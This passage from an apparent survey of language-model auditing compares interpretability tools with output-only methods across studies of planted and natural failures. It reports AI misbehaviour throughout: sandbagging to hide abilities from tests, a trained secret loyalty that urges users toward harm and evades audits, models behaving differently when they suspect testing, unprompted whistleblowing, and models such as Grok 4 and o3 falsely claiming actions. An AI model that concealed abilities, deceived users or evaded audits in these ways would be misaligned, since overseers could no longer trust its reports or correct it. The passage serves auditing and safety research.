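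*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) trains 3% to 25% of a target model's parameters on a behaviour the model may already have. This training brings out the behaviour more strongly in models that were hiding it, and it doesn't require searching for a revealing input or interpreting activations. The method distinguished test models from controls that differed only in lacking the hidden behaviour. Prefilling and sampling from personas other than the assistant failed to do this. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen model. But the auditor has to choose the behaviour to train on, so the method is better suited to testing for a suspected behaviour than to finding an unsuspected one.

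## What changes the outcome of these comparisons?

The best methods in *AuditBench* and in Cywiński and colleagues' study of secrets used only the target model's outputs. But those results depend on how the researchers planted the flaws in the test models and how readily the models reveal them when questioned. Changing either can make interpretability tools look better or worse than they are.

### Would the model have said it anyway?

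Suppose the kettle shop's customer service assistant steers buyers towards the shop's own brand. An auditor using a sparse autoencoder notices an "own brand" feature, asks the assistant whether it favours that brand, and gets a yes. A second auditor, without the tool, asks about delivery times and finds nothing. The second auditor might also have found the flaw by asking how the assistant chooses kettles, so the first auditor's success may not show that the tool was needed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

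They also state it formally. Let D be the answers the auditor has seen, V any explanation the model has written, and W the tool's output. The auditor has to predict the model's answer Y to a new input X. For an ideal auditor, the gain in accuracy from having W is at most

$$\text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation already settles the answer, I is zero and no tool can help. Otherwise the limit is loose. An I of 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a coin flip, already allows a gain of 5 points.

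To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow hidden rules. Each input lists ten named fields, and the model answers yes or no. In the car-buying scenario, for example, a rule might be to buy only red cars built after 2015. The rules use one to four fields, and the models fall into three groups:

- **Faithful:** the model learns to follow its answer with the true reason.
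- **No explanation:** the model learns only to answer, so asking for a reason produces little of use.
- **Misleading:** the model learns to give a confident reason based on fields that play no part in its rule.

Every auditor sees the same ten inputs and the model's answers to them. The baseline auditor gets nothing else. For those same inputs, each of the other auditors also gets either a prefilled explanation (the auditor starts a sentence giving a reason and the model finishes it) or the output of an internal tool. GPT-5.1 then proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other inputs. The auditor can't ask more questions, so a tool can't improve the results by suggesting better ones.

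| Addition to the ten answers | Faithful | No explanation | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Prefilling did best when the explanations were true and worst when they were misleading. When the models had learned no explanations, prefilling did slightly better than the logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing, which is meant to map the steps of a model's computation.

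Only two internal tools, the gradient tool and RelP (relevance patching), helped in the second and third groups, by about 3 to 5 points. The gradient tool measures how sensitive the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores is to each field. RelP is a related calculation with different rules for passing credit back through the layers. The advantage was larger when the auditor had less information. With three inputs instead of ten, RelP led the baseline by about 10 points. RelP was also much better at identifying which fields mattered than at raising accuracy, because the auditor still had to work out the exact thresholds.

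The logit lens mostly picked up the input's subject matter, so a high score for "colour" meant little more than that the input mentioned a colour. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule, after allowing for which field it was and its value. That share was 56% for RelP and 2% for the logit lens.

*Pando* classes the gradient tool and RelP as interpretability methods, but neither assigns a meaning to an internal state. The logit lens and SAE features do, and they added nothing reliable. The experiment therefore supports giving auditors access to a model's internals more than it supports interpreting those internals. Even without that access, a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers reached 76% to 79% in the three groups. The program was given the fact that the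 rule was a decision tree, and this information helped nearly as much as the internal signal.

### A loyalty that questions didn't reveal

Output-only methods can also fail completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to serve a particular politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encourage the user to take harmful action. They did this in about 70% of suitable test conversations, and almost never when the conversation concerned a different politician.

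The researchers then audited the models with five techniques that use fixed prompts. They questioned the model directly, prefilled its reply, prefilled its private notes, had it continue raw text, and had it write the user's side of the conversation. For each technique they wrote ten prompts and ran each three times. They also varied what the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knows | Detection rate of the five techniques |
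|---|---|
| The model may have a hidden objective | 0% |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% |
| Also the situation that triggers it | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the situation | 0% to 17% |

The highest rate, 17%, is only five of 30 attempts. In the first three rows, however, each model had no detections in 450 attempts, so the failure there is unlikely to be bad luck.

The successes of Petri, the automated auditor, were also hard to interpret, even when it was given both the politician and the situation. Checking by hand, the researchers found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of Petri's audits of the trained models, but the smallest *untrained* model also produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of audits. To test whether the 7-billion-parameter model favoured one politician in particular, they repeated its audits with four other politicians' names. The politician it was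 trained to favour stood out on three of Petri's four scores.

Lamerton and Roger tried no internal methods, so their study doesn't show that such methods would have worked. The loyalty might leave no sign in the activations until a conversation triggers it. They did have some success using the training data. A language model that read samples of it picked out many of the harmful examples, although it became less precise as these became rarer.

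### Looking inside to find hidden ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared output-only methods with internal ones for detecting sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. In a game run at the UK AI Security Institute, one team supplied five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models performed below their true ability on some tests unless they were given a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag.

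In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, when tossing a coin for each would have got two or three right on average. They rated all three honest models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. (They probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a win.)

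One of the honest models was a copy of the small model the auditors used as their honest reference, but with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate to them.

The probes were more accurate than the auditors' conclusions. The auditors had trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. Across many tests, scores were clearly higher for the sandbagger that the auditors had cleared, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, with some reason. Harmless stylistic habits also raised the scores of two other models. The auditors also found that the probe didn't work at all on the second sandbagger, because its score didn't rise when they told it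 to underperform.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much the score on the whole test improved, but had no time to do this for one of the honest models. One example shouldn't teach much to a model that lacks an ability, but it may cause a model that is hiding the ability to suddenly start using it. The fine-tuning exposed the sandbagger they had cleared, but their final total was still only two out of five. They had become less confident that the other sandbagger was underperforming on purpose, and had no time to train it on the one test where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so raised its score by 35 points.

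Training also caused false alarms. One honest model improved by 10 points on hard science questions, and the honest reference model improved by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the example's moves. Training on one example was therefore more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. It might also work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because models with a password may be unusually easy to unlock.

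The difficulty of the test models strongly affected the results. In an earlier trial with simpler models, auditors using only model outputs caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the honest ones. After the main game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found some suspicious features, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

### Test models that are too easy to read

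Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear marks in its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 test models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer:

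$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right)$$

Here j is one of the first five token positions in a text. This average was translated into likely tokens and also used as a steering vector. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments", even though the web texts were unrelated to finance.

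An auditing agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models with five questions, and for 82% without asking any. The best agent that saw only the models' outputs identified it for 39% with 50 questions.

This is a large advantage for an internal method, but it probably comes from how the models were trained. Every fine-tuning example shared a topic, so a model could improve its predictions by always favouring that topic. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three models by replacing the relevant part of the activations with the original model's. All three then predicted the fine-tuning texts less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

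The researchers also mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. At a one-to-one ratio, the agents averaged no more than 2 out of 5, roughly the score for naming the topic without any details. But mixing can also weaken the planted behaviour, and one of the three models learned the false facts in its training data noticeably less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace, so a flaw that arises during such training may be much harder to read than a planted one.

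The same problem explains why Cywiński and colleagues had to correct their early word-game results. In the revised paper, they describe the internal methods in those results as "unrealistically effective". The game used only 300 training conversations, so for the revision they added ten times as much unrelated chat. The same effect may partly explain why the logit lens succeeded with the word "smile" in the group's earlier study, since Minder and colleagues found traces of it in word-game models of that kind.

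### Test models that are too damaged to read

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that narrow training can also put internal tools at a disadvantage. They re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned no explanations. These models scored 86% as well as the original Gemma on a conversation test, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. Some defaulted so strongly to one-word answers that they gave no reason when asked for one, which made output-only auditing harder too.

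Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules with DPO, which trains models on pairs of answers. This restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so the logit lens's poor result in *Pando* may be partly due to damaged models.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) had already found that results from interpretability tools depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers train their test models. It planted three harmless quirks in a small model, using up to seven training recipes for each one. When Wang and colleagues tested 19 of these models, the logit lens again did better on the less damaged ones. Its performance correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

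Their largest experiment audited 163 medical models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Each had a planted bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. An auditing agent saw ten of the model's biased answers and then had 15 turns to investigate, two of which it could use on an internal tool. A judge then scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

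The results depended heavily on which bias the model had. The agent did best on the race bias, where all three internal tools helped: honesty steering, SAE features and the Jacobian lens (a relative of the logit lens). It did worst on the age bias, where honesty steering reduced its score by 0.21. Some models openly used the bias in their written reasoning and others rarely did. The more often they did so, the more successful an agent that used only outputs tended to be (a correlation of 0.79). The elicitation confounder can therefore appear even when nobody has trained the models to explain or conceal anything.

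More realistic models weren't consistently easier or harder to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in race-bias models with better medical knowledge, but less in gender-bias models with better conversation skills. These are correlations, so they don't show that restoring a model's abilities would change what a tool finds.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, which seems to contradict Minder and colleagues. On their medical models, mixing made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the chat data's formatting. But these models had almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was little to fix. It makes more sense to measure the traces first and mix in other data only if there are any.

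They also suggest moving a trained model's weights part of the way back towards the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In their example, a model with the age bias showed it just as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy recovered and its reasoning sounded more natural again, but at q = 0.6 and below it showed the bias too rarely to meet the researchers' threshold.

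### Do activation oracles help an auditing agent?

There is little direct evidence that activation oracles help an auditing agent much. In *AuditBench*, the group of internal tools that included them did only slightly better on average than plain chat. But the agent couldn't query the oracle itself. It received only the answers to one standard question, repeated five times for every token of the tool's fixed prompts. This tests a fixed report more than an oracle the agent could query about its latest suspicion.

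*Building Better Activation Oracles* compares oracles with simpler methods, though without an agent. An oracle trained for one narrow task often matched a linear probe but never did significantly better. In a test of whether a model would backtrack in its reasoning, an oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to match an output-only baseline and did better with 50. An oracle could still be more convenient than a probe, since it accepts new questions without requiring new labels.

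### Controls for a fair comparison

These results suggest several controls for anyone comparing internal and output-only methods:

- Give every auditor the same inputs and the same budget, including the cost of using tools. The auditor without internal tools should be able to ask the model for explanations.
- Run the same audit on the original model. Lamerton and Roger's untrained model shows that output-only methods need this control as much as internal ones.
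- Include honest models with harmless oddities, and count the false alarms.
- Check whether unrelated text reveals the planted flaw, and whether the model can still hold a normal conversation. If possible, plant each flaw with more than one training recipe.
- Vary how much the auditor knows in advance, and fix the methods before anyone reveals the answers.

None of these studies uses all of the controls, and most also need more test models or more auditors. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across their two games and a single team of auditors, which they acknowledge is too small a sample to estimate how often any method would catch a sandbagger.

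## What has each kind of method found in models not built as tests?

Test models have known, planted flaws, so researchers can score an auditor's findings against them. Without a list of known flaws for ordinary models, researchers have to confirm each failure in another way, and they don't know how many others the search missed. But failures found in ordinary models avoid one problem with planted flaws, which can be artificially easy or hard to read.

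### False accounts of what the model did

Anthropic published Petri's first results in October 2025, covering 14 models from several developers. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, giving each target 555 conversations and 2,775 scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for deceiving users without being prompted to, closely followed by Grok 4 and Kimi K2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with GPT-5 as the safest. However, Anthropic warned that Sonnet 4.5 often treated conversations as possible tests and that some of its scores were probably too favourable.

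In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with newer models and 181 scenarios instead of 111. Grok 4 stood out again for deceiving users. The researchers read its conversations and found that it would do something nobody had asked for, then misrepresent this when questioned. Newer models have since superseded all of those tested.

In 2025, Transluce had reported a similar fault in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have taken actions for the user that it had not taken. According to the news site Futurism, the model also defended these claims when challenged, and said it had used an external Mac. OpenAI's own tests give some support to the broader finding that o3 made things up. Its hallucination rate on an in-house accuracy test was 33%, about double that of the preceding reasoning model, though that test doesn't cover invented actions.

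Outputs are enough to find this kind of failure because the conversation often contains a record to check the claim against. Petri's auditor, for example, sees every tool call the target makes. An internal method might help determine whether the model represented its claim as false or merely produced a likely next sentence. Outsiders couldn't investigate this in o3 or Grok 4 because they didn't have the weights.

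### Reporting harmless acts

Petri's conversations also included whistleblowing, in which a target model reported its fictional employer's wrongdoing on its own initiative. The researchers already knew of this behaviour and used Petri to study what caused it. They read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, picked out four factors that might affect whistleblowing, and varied them across several models.

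Three of the factors had large effects. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they were acting autonomously, when the company's leaders were involved, and when there was real wrongdoing to report. But some tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said this was harmless.

Anthropic thinks the models may have been playing a part in what looked like a story, but this explanation is less certain than the behaviour itself. The clean-water documents included messages about keeping the dumping quiet, which might make a person suspicious too. The fourth factor, a remark that signals a plot, such as that a regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1. Whether a model represents a scenario as fiction depends on its internal states, so a probe for fiction could provide evidence that varying the prompts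 can't.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that an investigator model gets almost no feedback to learn from. If a target shows a behaviour in one of every 100,000 replies to a prompt, an investigator that samples 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce describes getting around this with a second model, called the proposal model. A standard bound shows how this can work. Let C be the set of replies that show the behaviour, and let the proposal model q write only replies in C. If p_M is the target's probability of writing a reply, then

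$$\log P_M(C \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p_M(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side increases as prompt x makes such replies more likely, even if the target never writes one during the search. The investigator can therefore tell which prompts bring the target closer to writing one. The calculation needs the target's token probabilities but not its activations.

A person still has to think of the behaviour before the search can start. Transluce has also begun to vary individual features of the prompts its investigators find, to see which features the behaviour depends on. Its published searches covered open models, so other researchers could use the models' activations to look for the same behaviours and compare the results.

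### Tokens the model had hardly learned

A search of model internals found one failure that nobody had been looking for. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were examining the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) of open GPT models. They noticed a group of strange tokens, some of them Reddit usernames. When they asked OpenAI's models of the time to repeat these tokens, the models answered evasively, wrote a different word or insulted the user.

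The likely cause was that the strings were common in the text that determined the vocabulary but rare in the text used for training, so training had barely adjusted their embeddings. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo developed an automatic scan for such tokens. It uses the embedding weights to pick out tokens that a model has probably hardly learned, then prompts the model to check them. They found such tokens in many open models.

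An output-only method could have found the same failure by asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so this is one of the few searches small enough to complete. But someone would have needed a reason to try it, and here the reason came from looking at the embeddings.

### Personas and broad misalignment

The best-known finding from studying models' internals explains a failure that researchers had already seen in outputs. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The models are only partly test models, because the researchers trained them to write insecure code but not to be malicious about anything else.

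Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to its activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured how much each feature changed after fine-tuning on bad advice:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\left(f_i^{\text{tuned}}(x) - f_i^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

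Here E is a set of 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and f_i is the average strength of feature i on a prompt. The 1,000 features with the largest average increases across nine misaligned models were each added to the original model's activations. Ten of them were especially effective at making it misbehave. Subtracting these ten from the misaligned models' activations made those models behave better.

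The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that learning to give bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it.

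Someone who saw only outputs might have reached the same explanation, because when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". But reading this wouldn't show that the persona caused the malicious answers. Adding and subtracting the feature gives fairly direct evidence that it did.

The toxic persona feature may also reveal a problem before a behavioural test does. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, but the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The higher activation is a sign of bad training data, but it's hard to say whether the models trained on 5% bad examples were also misaligned, because nobody observed them misbehaving.

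Another model, which Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding problems, provides better evidence. It also scored 0% on the main test, but the feature was more active than usual. Other behavioural tests then showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The feature had pointed to a real problem that the main test missed, though a wider set of behavioural tests also detected it.

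Wang and colleagues chose these features because they already knew what behaviour they wanted to explain. To see how much this mattered, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, where someone reading the labels might have noticed them. But they admit this was an easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

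Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on GPT-4o, but *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made otherwise aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of replies. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

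*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses a different objection, that such features might only describe a model that has already become misaligned. It identifies the relevant part of the activations before any misaligned model exists, and compares the effects of changing that part with the effects of changing a random part of the same size.

Wang and colleagues also found a failure that nobody had planted. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o without the usual safety training sometimes suggested suicide to users unprompted. Partly because of this, the model scored 7% on the misalignment test before any fine-tuning on bad advice. The evidence came from the model's replies, so anyone who could talk to it could have found the failure.

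### What system cards add

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model. Anthropic says it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so its system cards draw on both behavioural and internal evidence.

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) describes the use of interpretability tools in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to investigate questions with no known answer. These include whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so, was thinking about how it would be graded, or had negative emotions it didn't express. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

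The gap between internal and stated suspicion in Mythos Preview, mentioned earlier, suggests that interpretability tools can detect suspicion that a model doesn't state. An auditor who sees only outputs could make a test more realistic and see whether the model behaved differently, but that would measure the effect of suspicion, not how often it occurs.

Auditors were already worried that models might suspect they were being tested before interpretability tools gave them evidence of how common this was. That evidence also comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, ran the tools and chose which examples to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the activations.

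### Explaining ordinary mistakes

*Would this change your answer?* also contains the most direct test of whether interpretability tools help to explain natural behaviour. It uses an automatic pipeline called CHIVE to find odd behaviour in ordinary models and work out what caused it:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot users, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
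3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 descriptions of a short function for generating random numbers, apparently because the parameter names, "max" and "min", were misleading. When the agent changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

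CHIVE uses only the model's outputs. One run on 4,714 prompts cost about $3,300 in Opus fees and produced at least 1,700 verified investigations, at about $1.90 each. Most of the mistakes it found are minor, but few other methods have found so many unplanned behaviours with evidence of their causes.

The researchers then turned the edits into a prediction task. A predictor saw the transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. It could make up to five calls to an interpretability tool before estimating the probability that the claim was true. The three tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe an activation in words.

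The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
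| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. With Opus as the predictor, the tools also did not help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more calls or showing more activations made no difference. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this result.

The tools' outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the link between them. For the claims that were true, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause outright in only three of 479 cases. The descriptions were also misleading in one case, where Gemma filled in a streamer's name that the user hadn't mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor attributed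 the name to the streamer's fame and predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

For planted flaws, the tools can reveal something that isn't in the prompt, such as the secret word in the guessing game, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is often in the prompt, which the predictor already sees. CHIVE probably exaggerates this difference, because it keeps only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain. Interpretability might be more useful for behaviours with no such explanation, but it's also much harder to check whether the tool is right about them.

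### Could someone have guessed the cause?

Even if these tools are poor at predicting what an edit will do, they might suggest explanations that nobody would otherwise consider. The paper that introduced natural-language autoencoders gives four examples. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another, a model ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer.

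CHIVE described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models that couldn't have seen the paper. It asked them ten times per behaviour for their five best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the cause the tool had found was among a model's first three guesses at least six times out of ten.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: cause in first three guesses | Opus 4.5: cause in first three guesses |
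|---|---|---|
| Answering in the wrong language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring a wrong calculator result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

So the tool may not have been needed to come up with these explanations. But the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An investigator with three plausible guesses also has to find out which one is right, and if the guess is about training data, this may mean searching the data.

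### Finding what changed in a new version

Developers often update a model without listing every change in its behaviour. Model diffing means comparing the old and new versions to find these changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two model diffing methods. In both, the two versions answer the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

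In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence. The other method passes the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and looks for features that are active more often on one version's answers. Both methods need only the outputs of the models being compared, because the second uses the reader's activations rather than theirs. The study therefore tests whether SAE features describe text well, and doesn't show how well an auditor could do with access to the two models' own activations.

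The researchers used both methods to compare two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and both found changes that Google hadn't documented. The newer preview used more structured formatting. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The simpler method's output described the preview as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method's described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is easier to understand. The SAE method was better at detecting the increase in mathematical notation.

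Overall, the two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate on new prompts. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler method reported that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. On Cywiński and colleagues' model that secretly assumes the user is a woman, neither method found the assumption, which the model never expressed in its answers to the prompts used. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. They can score the differences a method reports but can't count the ones it misses, because nobody has a full list of what changed between two ordinary models.

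### Who can look, and what they publish

The number of discoveries made with each kind of method is a poor measure of how well it works, because it also depends on how many searches people run. Most outsiders can only query commercial models, so they run output-only searches. If researchers ran 1,000 output-only searches and 20 internal ones, and 5% of each succeeded, they could publish 50 output-only discoveries and only one internal discovery, even though both methods were equally likely to succeed.

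Official testers also often use simulated conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company, and the testers checked whether the models would misbehave when given the opportunity. Petri has since become a major part of the institute's tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

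Most studies of the internals of leading commercial models come from the companies that own the models. These companies decide what to study and publish, and other researchers can check only the parts that carry over to open models. Researchers can compare methods more fairly on open models, but these aren't always the models that people most want to know about.

Researchers rarely publish searches that find nothing. The null result for CHIVE's three interpretability tools is an exception. Anthropic also asked Petri's users to share negative results as well as discoveries. For most other methods, there is no count of failed searches on ordinary models, so nobody can work out how often a search succeeds.

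## What can be said about failures that no search finds?

Even a complete record of failed searches would say little about very rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in ten million conversations. If a tester tries n conversations at random, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer is

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^n \approx e^{-n/10{,}000{,}000}$$

If a model fails in one of every 10 million conversations, a tester needs about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A billion conversations with the public would produce about 100 failures.

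More generally, if n random tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n:

| Random tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 100 |

In thirty million tests, the judge's false alarms would also far outnumber the real failures. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it will flag about 300,000 of them, along with about three real failures.

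These limits apply only if the tests resemble real use. Finding no failures with GCG or an auditing agent gives no such limit, because neither tries inputs at random. An agent that tries 1,000 variations of one scenario provides very little evidence about other scenarios.

### Reweighting a biased sample

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model fails when the rate is too low to measure by random testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compare two approaches. Both need a precise failure criterion and a precise description of how likely each input is.

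One approach is importance sampling. The searcher draws inputs from a distribution that favours failures, then corrects for the bias. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the searcher's distribution. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

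The middle step multiplies and divides by q(x), so q(x) must be above zero for every failing input that can occur in ordinary use.

For example, suppose the word "sterling" appears in one complaint in 100,000, and the kettle shop's classifier mislabels 1% of the complaints that contain it. The true failure rate is one in ten million. The searcher builds a test set in which half the complaints contain the word. Such complaints are 50,000 times as common there as in ordinary use, so the searcher gives each failure a weight of 1/50,000. In 10,000 tests, the classifier mislabels about 50 complaints, and the estimate is 50 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 10,000, which is one in ten million. 10,000 tests were enough, instead of 30 million, only because the searcher already suspected the word.

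Suppose the classifier also fails on one complaint in a million for an unrelated reason, which makes the true rate 11 times as high. The test set has only 5,000 complaints without "sterling", so only about one attempt in 200 will include one that fails for this reason. In the other 199, the estimate stays at about one in ten million. Importance sampling is still right on average, because the rare attempts that include the second kind of failure greatly overestimate the rate, but a searcher normally makes only one attempt.

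Wu and Hilton built two versions for language models, and both use gradients to find tokens that push the model towards the failure. The simpler version treats each token position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, using token swaps adapted from GCG, and aims for the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{z_t(x)/T}$$

where z_t is the model's score for the output token that counts as a failure, and T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. The random walk can find failures that depend on a combination of tokens. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding failures can be used for importance sampling, provided that the searcher can compute the weights.

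### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling has to find failing inputs, so it doesn't work when the search finds none. Activation extrapolation needs only ordinary inputs. It runs the model on them, fits a distribution to the model's internal values, and works out how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce a failure.

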